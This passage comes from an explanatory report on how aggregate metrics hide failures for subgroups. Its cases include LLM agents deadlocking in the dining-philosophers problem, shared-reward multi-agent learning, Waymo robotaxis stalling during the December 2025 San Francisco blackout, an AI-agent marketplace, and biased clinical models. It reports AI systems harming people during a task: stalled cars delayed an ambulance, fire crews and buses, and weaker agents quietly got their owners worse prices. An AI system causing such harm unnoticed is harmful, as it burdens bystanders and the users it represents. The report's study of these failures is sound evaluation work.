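| Random actions | 30 | 13% | 0.303 | 0.568 |

GPT-5.2, Claude and Grok have almost the same throughput, but GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 5 of its 20 runs, Claude in 11 and Grok in 14. Grok's philosophers made up for the extra deadlocks by eating more in the other runs, or before the deadlocks began. Someone choosing a model by throughput would therefore see no reason to prefer GPT-5.2 to Grok. The difference between those two models' deadlock rates is too large to attribute easily to chance, but 20 runs are too few to show whether Claude's rate differs from either of theirs.

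In a true deadlock all five philosophers go hungry, so the subgroup that the average conceals is a set of bad runs rather than one unlucky agent. An evaluator can find these runs by comparing throughput across runs. Counting meals by seat would reveal a different problem, such as a philosopher who rarely eats in any run.

Hasan and BusiReddyGari then took Gemini, the model that deadlocked most often, and changed its instructions or let its philosophers talk before acting.

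| Condition for Gemini 2.5 Flash | Deadlock rate | Meals per timestep | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 90% | 0.146 | 0.830 |
| Prompt without a stated goal | 100% | 0 | 1.000 |
| One round of messages | 87% | 0.141 | 0.882 |
| Three rounds of messages | 0% | 0.557 | 0.692 |
| Advice to predict the neighbours' moves | 5% | 0.585 | 0.623 |
| Advice to wait sometimes ("symmetry-breaking") | 0% | 0.275 | 0.512 |
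| Fixed order for picking up forks | 0% | 0.733 | 0.409 |

Three rounds of messages ended the deadlocks, while one round made little difference. Giving the philosophers a memory of the last three or five timesteps didn't detectably help. Deadlocks were much rarer at a larger table, and with ten philosophers Gemini deadlocked in only 10% of runs.

The fairness score, like throughput, can mislead when read alone. Without a stated goal, no philosopher ate in any run, yet the score was a perfect 1.000 because everyone had the same number of meals, zero. Gemini looks fairer than GPT-5.2 under the standard prompt for a similar reason. Many of Gemini's runs had few or no meals, so there was little to divide unequally.

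Among the conditions without deadlock, the one with the most meals was the least fair. Its prompt set a fixed order in which even-numbered philosophers took the right fork first and odd-numbered ones took the left fork first. All 20 runs produced 22 meals and a fairness score of 0.409. The score would be about the same if two philosophers split all the meals equally and the other three ate nothing, although other divisions could produce it too. The fork order and the rule for settling ties both depend on fixed seat numbers, so the same philosophers probably got fewer meals in every run. The prompt also left out the request to share meals fairly, so the fork order may not be the only cause of the unfairness.

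The symmetry-breaking prompt ended deadlock but with a larger drop in meals. Hasan and BusiReddyGari attribute its low throughput to a rule that reduces the meals of philosopher 0, the one in the first seat. But the prompt they print advises every philosopher to wait a turn or two now and then instead of always grabbing a fork. Waiting would lower throughput even if it affected everyone equally. The average fairness score of 0.512 shows that meals were unequal within runs, but without a count for each seat, it doesn't show that philosopher 0 ate less than the others. The average would be the same if a different philosopher went hungry in each run.

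### Robots that share a processor

The AI models that control robot arms are often too large to run on the robot, so several robots may share one processor elsewhere and compete for its computing time. Each robot sends camera images to the processor and receives a short sequence of actions. If a robot finishes those actions before the next sequence arrives, it has to pause.

*Action Chunk Scheduling for Batched Robot Policy Serving* (Bansal, He and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of deciding which robots to serve next. In one experiment, five of ten robot arms picked toy bricks off a moving turntable and the other five sorted stationary bricks. The turntable robots needed new instructions more often because the bricks moved while they were acting. From each sequence of actions they received, they used at most ten, which took a third of a second, while the sorting robots used up to 20. The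 table gives the number of bricks handled per minute.

| Rule for serving robots | Per turntable robot | Per sorting robot | All ten robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take turns | 3.87 | 9.07 | 64.67 |
| Serve whoever will run out soonest | 3.13 | 9.40 | 62.67 |
| Plan ahead, equal weights | 3.60 | 9.67 | 66.33 |
| Plan ahead, turntable robots weighted five times | 6.13 | 6.53 | 63.33 |

The second and fourth rules have nearly the same total, but under the fourth the turntable robots handled almost twice as many bricks and the sorting robots 30% fewer. The sorting robots also spent 46% of their time with no action to carry out, up from 8%. An operator who needs the turntable cleared would choose the fourth rule, while one who is paid for each brick would have little reason to prefer it. The two groups handled almost equal numbers of bricks under the fourth rule, but that alone doesn't make it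 fair, since their jobs differ in difficulty.

With only one of the ten robots working at a turntable, the fleet's total was higher when that robot was given extra weight. Its count rose from 3.67 bricks per minute under the soonest-to-run-out rule to 8.33, and the fleet's total rose from 83.00 to 98.67. The turntable robot accounted for less than a third of the fleet's increase. The other nine also handled more bricks, even though they spent more time without an action.

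Bansal and colleagues suggest that their planner may have made movements smoother by letting robots start more sequences from the beginning. They also warn that the figures are noisy, because they ran each rule for only three one-minute trials in each setting.

### Unequal results from a shared reward

Researchers who train groups of agents had noticed unequal results years before. In *Learning Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems*, Jiang and Lu (2019) put four agents on a grid with one resource that only one agent could occupy at a time. When each agent learned to maximise its own reward, the resource was in use 96% of the time. One agent typically held it 88% of the time, and the worst-off agent never got it.

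Rewarding all four agents for the group's average result reduced the inequality but didn't remove it. The most successful agent then held the resource 46% of the time and the least successful 5%. Use of the resource also fell to 84%. The average gives the agents no direct reason to share, since it is the same whichever agent holds the resource. Jiang and Lu add that each agent has little influence on the average, which makes it harder to learn from.

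A shared reward can also lead agents to take on different roles. In *Cooperative Multi-Agent Fairness and Equivariant Policies*, Grupen, Selman and Lee (2022) trained groups of pursuers to catch a fleeing agent. The pursuers learned to coordinate well only when they all shared the reward for a capture. In their best strategy, most of them drove the target towards one particular pursuer, which made the capture.

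Grupen and colleagues treat this as unfair because they credit the reward to the agent that makes the capture. But the pursuers doing the driving were neither stuck nor idle, and the team needed them. Counting captures would make them look like failures, just as counting goals would make a goalkeeper look useless. Before treating an unequal count as a problem, an evaluator has to check that the count measures something each agent ought to have. That is easier to argue for the philosophers' meals or deliveries to waiting customers than for captures.

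### What a more equal division costs

Jiang and Lu also designed a reward that favours both high use and equal shares. If *u<sub>i</sub>* is agent *i*'s average reward so far and *ū* is the average across all the agents, agent *i* receives

(*ū*/*c*) / (*ε* + |*u<sub>i</sub>*/*ū* − 1|)

where *c* is the most an agent can earn in one timestep and *ε* is a small constant, set at 0.1, that prevents division by zero. The top of the fraction grows when the group as a whole does better. The bottom grows when the agent moves away from the average in either direction. An agent exactly at the average receives ten times *ū*/*c*, while one 40% above or below it receives only twice *ū*/*c*. An agent that is far ahead can therefore gain by leaving some of the resource to others.

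With this reward, the four agents used the resource 90% of the time, and their individual shares ranged from 18% to 28%. Total use was six percentage points lower than with the selfish agents, a difference within the variation between training runs. The worst-off agent's share rose from zero to 18%. Some loss of use is unavoidable in this game because the agents have to change places.

The drop in resource use also depended on how the agents learned. The 90% result came from agents that could switch between several learned behaviours, one of which was to pursue the resource. When each agent had to learn a single behaviour from the same reward, use fell to 57%. Most of that 39-percentage-point drop came from the training method, but an evaluator who saw only the 57% result might attribute all of it to fairness.

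In some settings, sharing didn't lower the total. In another of Jiang and Lu's games, ten agents hunted targets and became larger and faster with each catch, so an early lead tended to grow. Selfish agents made 791 catches, with 202 going to the most successful agent and one to the least. Agents trained with the fairness reward made 830, with each agent making between 79 and 94. The gap between the totals is small compared with the variation between training runs, so it is safer to conclude that the fairness reward didn't lower the total than that it raised it.

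The benefit of the fairness reward was much clearer when agents depended on one another's output. In a simulated factory, five agents each made a different part, and every product needed all five. Agents with the fairness reward completed 48 products, selfish agents 19, and agents rewarded for the group's average nine. In the last group, one agent made 71 parts, most of which were useless because another agent had made only nine. The worst-performing agent limits the number of finished products, so counting products would reveal a shortage that counting parts would hide.

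How much fairness reduces performance can also depend on how hard the task is. Grupen and colleagues made their pursuers interchangeable, so that if two of them swapped positions they would also swap actions, and none had a permanent role. They used the pursuers' speed relative to the target as a measure of skill. Making fast pursuers interchangeable did not reduce captures, since each could catch the target alone. As the pursuers became slower and needed one another more, fairness reduced captures by more. Pursuers trained with a softer rule, which only encouraged interchangeable behaviour, caught more targets than those trained with the strict rule and were still fairer than those trained with neither.

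How much efficiency a fairer system loses also depends on the system it is compared with. In *Cooperation and Fairness in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Aloor, Nayak and colleagues (2024) trained agents to spread out over a set of goals. They measured efficiency by the total distance the agents travelled and fairness by how similar their individual distances were. Agents trained on goal assignments that kept the longest journey as short as possible were 21% fairer and 7% less efficient than agents trained on assignments that minimized total distance. They were 5% fairer and 14% more efficient than agents trained on random assignments. An operator whose current system is far from optimal may therefore be able to improve both fairness and efficiency.

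The strength of the protection also matters. In simulations with ten robots, Bansal and colleagues varied the extra weight given to robots that needed frequent instructions. When five robots needed them, giving those robots triple weight lowered the fleet's total by 2.5% compared with serving whichever robot would run out of instructions soonest, while giving them five times the weight lowered it by 40%. When only one robot needed frequent instructions, fivefold weight lowered the total by about 5%.

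## What the totals left out in robotaxi fleets and an agent marketplace

Researchers can look up what happened to every agent in a simulation, but a robotaxi operator holds most of the records about its vehicles on public streets. Some of the people those vehicles affect are not customers, so the operator's performance figures may leave them out.

### The blackout of 20 December 2025

On a Saturday in December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, reported in a filing to the state regulator that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. (Waymo, 2026).

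A Waymo car treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes it first asks a remote human assistant to confirm that it can cross safely, and waits for an answer. According to Waymo, the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 3 p.m., Waymo began returning cars to the depot because of power cuts at its own facilities. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above their usual level, answers took longer, and some cars stayed where they were at dark intersections. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its taxi service and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or call them back.

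The cars were still in the way after that. According to the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), reported incidents peaked between 6 and 8 p.m. The agency, which manages the city's streets and runs its Muni buses and trams, was also writing on behalf of the police, the fire department and the emergency dispatchers.

### How the queue for help grew

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. The figure is from February 2026, and the number on duty during the blackout may have been different. This ratio works as long as cars rarely need help and need it at different times, but during a blackout, hundreds of cars can run into the same problem within minutes.

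Suppose 20 assistants each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. If 30 requests arrive each minute, hardly any car waits long. If 45 arrive, the queue grows by five a minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask will wait almost four minutes. The 50% increase in requests has made the wait long enough to block a junction. A real queue would grow more slowly, because a waiting car sends no new requests. For the same reason, the number of requests understates how much help the fleet would have needed to keep moving. Similarly, a load tester that waits for each reply before sending another request undercounts slow replies.

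Stopped cars can also trap one another. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith points to pictures from that evening of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. To clear such a jam, somebody may have to free particular cars first, which is hard if the system handles each car's request separately. Smith also speculates that Waymo was bad at sorting and assigning requests once they exceeded its capacity, which would have made delays longer than a staff shortage alone would. Waymo later told city supervisors that it had created a system for prioritising operational problems, which fits Smith's guess but doesn't confirm it.

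Most remote assistants could not have moved a car themselves. They give advice, which the car's software may or may not follow. Only a team in the United States that handles crashes and other safety incidents could move a stopped vehicle, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, said the trouble with the stalled cars appeared to be an "operational management failure" by Waymo rather than a software failure in the cars (Fortune, 2025). Each car that asked for confirmation and waited was working as Waymo had designed it to, so a test of a single car would probably have found nothing wrong.

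### What counts as a stoppage

The public knows how often the cars stopped because the regulator had defined a stop a year earlier. Until then, robotaxi companies gave the California Public Utilities Commission quarterly totals of collisions, citations and complaints. The commission could not tell from these totals whether incidents clustered in certain places or at certain times of day, and the totals contained no details of cars that had simply stopped. The commission's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) replaced the totals with a record of each incident and added a new category, the stoppage event.

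A stoppage event occurs when a self-driving car stops, cannot proceed without outside help, and remains stopped for longer than a set time. Help includes advice from a remote assistant. Waiting at a red light, giving way and picking up passengers do not count. But if a car stops for a routine reason and then can't continue without help, the duration is measured from when it first stopped.

For stops of 30 seconds or more, the commission requires companies to report monthly figures for the whole fleet, such as the average and median time until the car moved again. Companies must also report each stop of two minutes or more during passenger service separately, including when and where it happened, whether the car had a passenger, whether it was blocking a traffic lane, a transit vehicle or an emergency crew, and how the stop ended.

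Waymo, Cruise and Zoox had argued for a narrower rule under which they would report a stopped car only if someone had to retrieve it. Waymo counted 1,593 stops for the blackout under the two-minute rule, while the narrower rule would have produced at most 63 reports.

### Events, cars and crossings

The figures that Waymo and the city published count different things.

| Count | Unit | Number | Whose records |
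|---|---|---|---|
| Dark traffic lights crossed | Crossings | Over 7,000 | Waymo |
| Robotaxis in the affected area | Cars | 829 | Waymo |
| Stops of two minutes or more | Events | 1,593 | Waymo |
| Stops that ended with a retrieval | Events | At most 63 | Waymo |
| Reports about self-driving cars at a named place | Incidents | 42 | City |
| Muni vehicles blocked | Incidents | 7 | City |
| Fire department responses impeded | Incidents | 3 | City |

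Some accounts mistook the 1,593 events for cars. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority, in its report of a city hearing in March 2026, wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, and Local News Matters wrote that over 1,500 had become inoperable. Waymo had only 829 cars in the area, and a company spokesperson gave The Voice of San Francisco a similar number, so some cars must have stopped more than once. The average of 1.9 stops per car doesn't show how the stops were distributed. Every car could have stopped about twice, or a minority could have stopped many times while the rest drove normally.

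Waymo reported that over 96% of the 1,593 stops ended when the car drove on by itself, and that staff or other people had to retrieve the car in the rest. That means there were at most 63 retrievals, although the Transportation Authority wrote "at least 63". Some of the retrieved cars had parked out of the way of traffic, so not all of them were obstructions.

The 96% measures how the stops ended, so a car that drove on after three minutes counts the same as one that drove on after 50. Like any overall rate, it also counts a car in a quiet side street the same as one in front of an ambulance. Each stop lasted at least two minutes, so the fleet stood still for at least 53 hours in total, but Waymo's figures don't provide an upper limit.

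The first and largest figure came from Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, which reported a few days after the blackout that the cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights that Saturday. The post acknowledged delays and congestion but gave no count of stops. Crossings alone are a poor measure of how well the fleet coped, because a stalled car no longer adds to the count. Dividing the stops by the crossings would not give a failure rate either, because some stops had nothing to do with traffic lights.

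Waymo made that last point in its defence. In its filing, the company argued that the 1,593 stops do not indicate its effect on traffic, because they also include stops caused by erratic drivers, congestion from the blackout, or routine conditions such as waiting behind another stationary vehicle. It also said that only an expert who reviewed each stop could tell whether the car had needed help. If the count includes routine stops, it is too high by the regulator's own definition, which excludes them. But drivers behind a stopped robotaxi wait just as long whatever made it stop. Waymo also caused some of the congestion, so a robotaxi stuck behind another robotaxi would be a result of the original failure.

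### The people outside the count

Emergency crews' own records show three cases in which Waymo cars got in their way. At 2:20 p.m., the first firefighters to reach the burning substation found a Waymo car blocking traffic and had to spend time moving it so that other crews could get in. This was well before Waymo says the trouble began.

Dispatchers sent out an ambulance at 5:14 p.m., but a disabled Waymo car stopped it on the way. City staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency workers at 5:28 and again at 5:55 to ask when somebody would come. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. The city's filing gives no information about the patient, so it is unclear whether the delay caused or worsened an injury.

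The third case was a fire near Grant Avenue. The first crew arrived within four minutes, but a Waymo car blocked another unit on its way. A dispatcher who called the hotline was still on hold at 5:53 p.m., 21 minutes after the city had first told robotaxi companies to keep out of the area. Altogether, dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline between about 3 and 8 p.m. and spent two hours and 36 minutes on them, mostly on hold. They also received about 40% more emergency calls than usual that day.

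Stopped Waymo cars also delayed public transport passengers. They blocked Muni vehicles in seven of the reported incidents and held up one vehicle for 41 minutes. A count of Waymo's completed trips would not include these passengers because they were not Waymo's customers on those trips.

The city's records are also incomplete. SFMTA found 42 separate incidents between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most were reported through calls to the city's non-emergency number. Residents may have been quicker to report a stopped car during a blackout, which would exaggerate the increase. But SFMTA believes it heavily undercounted incidents, because its workers prioritized running the service over writing reports. It also says it can't easily separate the effects of the robotaxis from those of the power cut. The individual delays are stronger evidence than the comparison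 between the two Saturdays, because the city can connect each delay to a particular obstruction.

Waymo's records may also be incomplete. The company knew of two cases in which emergency workers had moved its cars by hand, while the city knew of at least four.

At the hearing in March, Waymo opened with a different figure, saying that its cars had 88% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse in San Francisco than human drivers did. If that is right, many people are better off with the robotaxis than without them. But the people waiting for the ambulance or the Muni vehicle that evening may still have been worse off, and a crash rate doesn't measure delays.

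### The missing durations and locations

Waymo at first declined to say how many cars had stopped. At a meeting with the regulator on 9 January 2026, its representative cited trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The company published the count three weeks later but did not give up its claim that such data are confidential.

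The regulator's rules require companies to record the time and place of every long stop, so the details of most of these stops should exist. But San Francisco can't see them because Waymo claims they are confidential. The city wants to know how long the cars stood still and how close they were to fire stations, hospitals and tram lines, so it can plan for an earthquake or a larger fleet. It offered to review the stops with Waymo. At the March hearing, Waymo again declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic, or how many remote assistants it has relative to the size of its fleet.

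Knowing how long the stops lasted could settle part of the argument. If most of the 1,530 or more stops that ended without a retrieval were only slightly over two minutes, Waymo would have a good case that the total exaggerates the disruption. If several hundred lasted half an hour, the 96% figure would describe the evening poorly. In August 2025, four months before the blackout, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* proposed tracking stops of over two minutes, stops of over 15 minutes and retrievals separately. These three numbers would show much more than one percentage does, without revealing where any car was.

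In February, SFMTA asked the California Public Utilities Commission to reject the confidentiality claims. The commission's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a September proposal in the same proceeding, covers matters such as permits and airports but does not list access to stoppage data among its issues.

The California Department of Motor Vehicles announced other rule changes in April 2026 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Companies must now answer calls from emergency workers within 30 seconds, and officials can close areas to robotaxis during an emergency, according to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*. A draft of the rules also added reporting on how stopped vehicles affect emergency crews, railways and other people on the street, according to SFMTA's comments.

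Waymo has set up alerts for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights and can now tell its cars that an area has lost power, so that they ask for help less often. These measures are specific to blackouts. Stalled Waymo cars caused another large traffic jam during the city's Fourth of July celebrations in 2026, and the mayor then asked the state for stricter standards, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State*.

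### An outage too large to miss

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis run by Apollo Go, the Chinese company Baidu's service, stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan and could not move. At least 100 cars stalled, according to a traffic police officer cited in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). The police blamed a "system failure" but were still investigating its cause the next day.

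The San Francisco cars mostly drove on after a delay, so they could still add to the day's trips and crossings. The Wuhan cars stayed stopped, so any count of trips in progress would have fallen at once, and the police received reports the same evening. A count of stopped cars would not show what the passengers went through. The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic and called the police. Local media reported that some passengers were in the cars for nearly two hours.

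### A market where some people had weaker agents

An AI agent can get its owner a bad price without any visible sign, unlike a robotaxi that blocks a road. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this in December 2025 with 69 employees in its San Francisco office, each with a $100 budget. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy and at what prices. An agent based on Claude then advertised each person's goods on the office chat system, haggled and closed deals, and the owners could not step in.

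Anthropic ran the market four times with the same people. In runs A and D, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In runs B and C, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model, instead. Only run A led to a real exchange of goods. Participants did not learn which run was real or how the runs differed until they had filled in a survey about the results.

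Run A produced the headline figures of 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Nobody in run A had a weaker agent, so these figures can't show how much an owner loses by having one. That evidence comes from the mixed runs, B and C.

| Measure | Opus compared with Haiku | Runs used |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | B and C |
| Chance that an item sold | 6.6 points higher (not statistically significant) | B and C |
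| Price of 44 items that each model sold once | $3.64 higher | B and C |
| Price when selling | $2.68 higher | All four |
| Price when buying | $2.45 lower | All four |

The last two estimates use all 782 deals in the four runs. Runs A and D had no Haiku agents, but their deals help establish each item's usual price, which lets Anthropic compare prices for the same item. The difference between the models still comes from runs B and C.

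These gaps are large for such a small market. The average price was $20.05, so a seller with a Haiku agent lost about 13% of that. Counting both parties to each deal, participants averaged 5.7 deals per run, so two fewer is a drop of more than a third. In one case, a Haiku agent sold a broken folding bicycle for $38, while an Opus agent sold it for the same owner to the same buyer for $65.

A total would miss the price gap. If a lamp sells for $23 instead of $20, the seller is $3 better off and the buyer is $3 worse off. The number of deals and the two people's combined gain stay the same, while the total value of sales rises. An evaluator can't see the buyer's loss without knowing which agent represented whom.

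### Why the survey did not find the loss

Asking participants about their deals didn't reveal which of them the system had served badly. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Opus users were 0.2 points more satisfied with their deals on a seven-point scale, but that difference could easily be chance.

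Participants also ranked the four sets of purchases and sales that their agents had made for them. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result. A preference for Opus is what one would expect, but with so few people, it would have taken a split of about 20 to 8 to rule out chance with any confidence. The survey therefore doesn't show whether people noticed the difference.

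Averaging the fairness ratings can also hide unfair deals, because the scale's midpoint stands for a fair deal and ratings at opposite ends can cancel out. A mean of 4 could come from deals that everyone considered fair, or from equal numbers of deals favouring each side. The distribution of ratings would distinguish the two.

Even a perfect survey might have missed the loss, because people judge a price by what they know. The owner of the broken bicycle could see that $38 was a plausible price for it. Anthropic did show participants the results of all four runs, but each run gave them a different mix of goods as well as different prices. A person may reasonably prefer a run that got them a snowboard, even at a bad price, over one that got them a well-priced lamp.

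Participants were assigned models at random. If they had picked their own, the ones who chose Opus might also have owned better goods or set higher prices, making it hard to tell how much difference the model made. A similar problem arose with bargaining style, which participants did choose. Those who told their agents to bargain aggressively sold their goods for about $6 more, but they had also asked for about $26 more to begin with. Once Anthropic accounted for asking prices, it found no significant benefit from aggressive bargaining.

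Users were randomly assigned a model, but the deals that went ahead were not random. Anthropic warns that Opus agents may have found better opportunities, in which case the price estimates would be too high. Part of what an Opus user gained also came from a Haiku user on the other side of the deal, so the gap doesn't show what would happen if everyone switched to Opus. Buyers and sellers would then be equally well represented, and most of the price advantage should disappear.

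The participants were volunteers from a single AI company who traded spare belongings with colleagues, using money the company gave them. Only 52 of the 69 finished the survey. Anthropic calls the experiment a pilot, and the dollar amounts may not carry over to newer models or to markets where companies try to exploit customers' agents. A bigger price gap might also be easier to notice. People often check what others paid for a car or what others earn before agreeing to a salary, but hardly anyone compares prices for a bag of ping-pong balls.

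### Who could have noticed

The stops in San Francisco became known because a regulator had already required companies to count them. That count did not include the ambulance's 40-minute delay, which was in the fire department's dispatch records. The Haiku users' losses would not have appeared in either kind of record, because their agents kept trading and the users had no particular reason to complain. Finding those losses required comparing users who had been randomly assigned stronger or weaker agents, which only a company that controls the assignment can do. An outside researcher could approximate this by having agents based on different models bargain for the same item, but would learn nothing about customers whose agents the company had already chosen.

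## Subgroup failures documented in clinical machine learning

Hospitals record who their patients are, what the doctors found and often what happened afterwards, so researchers with access to these records can check a model's results separately for each group of patients. Clinical machine learning has therefore produced some of the best-documented cases in which a model scored well on average but performed badly for a subgroup.

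### Coarse labels and rare dangers

Developers usually train and test medical models on a short list of diagnoses, but a single label such as "lung cancer" covers tumours that look different on a scan and need different treatment. Serious forms of a disease also tend to be rarer than mild ones, so the cases where mistakes do the most harm affect the average least. By the late 2010s, developers often relied on averages to claim that their models matched human experts.

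In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) gave the name "hidden stratification" to the presence of unlabelled subgroups on which a model does much worse than its average performance suggests. They expected it to occur when a subgroup is rare, when its labels are unreliable, when its visible signs are faint, or when the model relies on a spurious feature, one that often accompanies the disease but isn't part of it.

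They used two common scores. Sensitivity is the share of patients with a disease whom the model flags. The AUC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with the disease higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect.

| X-ray task | Overall score | Weak subgroup | Share of positive cases | Subgroup score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
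| Hip fracture | Sensitivity 98.1% | Subtle fractures | 6% | 90.0% |
| Hip fracture | Sensitivity 98.1% | Cervical fractures | 13% | 91.1% |
| Abnormal bone or joint | AUC 0.91 | Degenerative joint disease | 43% | 0.76 |
| Collapsed lung | AUC 0.87 | No chest drain | 20% | 0.77 |

### Three ways to find a hidden subgroup

The hip and joint results came from schema completion, in which an expert decides in advance which subgroups matter and labels the test cases by subgroup. For the hip model, a radiologist sorted 643 fractures by location and appearance. The model missed about 12 fractures, including about seven cervical fractures, which run through the neck of the thigh bone.

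The joint X-rays came from a dataset with only two labels, normal and abnormal. Degenerative disease was the most common of the three abnormalities examined, so rarity does not explain the model's poor score on it. The original labels marked only 60% of these cases as abnormal, so the model learned from many mislabeled examples. X-rays showing metal implants made up only 11% of the abnormal cases, yet the model scored 0.98 on them because metal is easy to see. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues note that the weakness on degenerative disease probably matters little to patients, since the condition is seldom urgent.

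Schema completion can't reveal a subgroup that the expert didn't think of, and a new treatment that changes how patients look on a scan can make the list out of date. The collapsed-lung result came from error auditing, in which someone looks for patterns in the model's mistakes. The model had learned from a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewing its errors noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition, and then labelled every collapsed lung in the test set as having a drain or not.

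In a test of a model that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, four in five patients with the condition had a chest drain. The model's AUC was 0.94 on X-rays with a drain and 0.77 on the rest. Its positive results were correct 90% of the time for patients with a drain and 60% of the time for those without. A patient with a drain is already being treated and is usually in little danger, while an untreated collapsed lung can kill. The model therefore did worse on the patients who most needed a diagnosis, probably because it had partly learned to recognise drains.

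The published scores aren't quite consistent. If all three scores used the same X-rays without a collapsed lung as the comparison, an 80:20 weighted average of 0.94 and 0.77 would give an overall AUC of about 0.91, not 0.87. The overall figure may come from slightly different cases or labels, but the 0.17 gap between the subgroups is much larger than this discrepancy.

Error auditing takes less labelling than schema completion but depends on what the auditor notices, and a rare subgroup may produce too few errors to form a pattern. In algorithmic measurement, software proposes the subgroups and a person inspects them. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues took the model's internal representation of each positive case, a long list of numbers, and grouped similar cases into two to five clusters with k-means, a standard method. They then compared clusters with high and low error rates.

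For collapsed lungs, 17% of the cases in the high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster, so a person comparing them would have had a good chance of noticing the difference. The method failed for the joint X-rays, where metal implants appeared in 29% of one cluster and 26% of the other, and degenerative disease in 12% and 8%. Clustering can separate a subgroup only if the model represents its members differently from other cases. More recent search algorithms try to improve on this method.

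### Predicted cost in place of need

All three techniques look for cases that a model gets wrong. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) documented a failure in which the model's predictions were accurate but its developer had chosen the wrong thing to predict.

American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Many choose patients using commercial software that scores each person's risk. Obermeyer and colleagues studied one widely used product at a large academic hospital, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically selected patients with scores in the top 3% and asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th percentile.

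At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker to get the same score, even though the software did not use race as an input. This happened because the manufacturer had trained the software to predict how much a patient would cost in the following year, as a proxy for how much care the patient would need. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower costs, including poverty, difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors.

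Reporting the software's accuracy separately by race would not have exposed this. Among patients in the top 5% of predicted risk, care went on to cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients, so the predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. The researchers could see the bias only when they linked the scores to medical records of diagnoses, blood tests and blood pressure readings.

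To estimate how many people the proxy had excluded, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. The share of Black patients among those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. However, the simulation used illnesses recorded in the year that the software was meant to predict, which would not be known in advance. Two models that the researchers trained in the same way are a better guide to what a different target could achieve in practice. Black patients made up 26.7% of the highest-risk group for the model that predicted chronic conditions, compared with 14.1% for the model that predicted cost.

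Changing the target made the model somewhat worse at finding expensive patients. The highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs under the new model, compared with 16.5% under the cost model.

Human review did little to correct the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected from choosing at random among patients with similar scores. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A target that combined health with cost reduced the excess to 7,758.

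### Sick patients labelled healthy

The diagnoses a model learns from can also introduce a proxy. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained models on three public collections of chest X-rays and on a combined set of 707,626 images from 129,819 patients. The models' average AUC across diagnoses ranged from 0.81 to 0.86, at or near the best published results at the time.

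They then measured the underdiagnosis rate, the share of patients with a disease whom the model labelled as healthy. In the collection from a Boston hospital, the rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Patients who belonged to two of these groups often had even higher rates. Hispanic women, for example, had a higher rate than White women.

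The opposite error, finding disease in a healthy patient, was generally less common in the groups with high underdiagnosis. The models therefore leaned towards calling these patients healthy. Lower accuracy alone should have made both kinds of error more common.

The pattern did not hold in the collection from a research hospital run by the US National Institutes of Health, where men and patients over 80 had the highest underdiagnosis rates. The hospital admits only patients whose illnesses it is studying, and the test set contained few images of people over 80.

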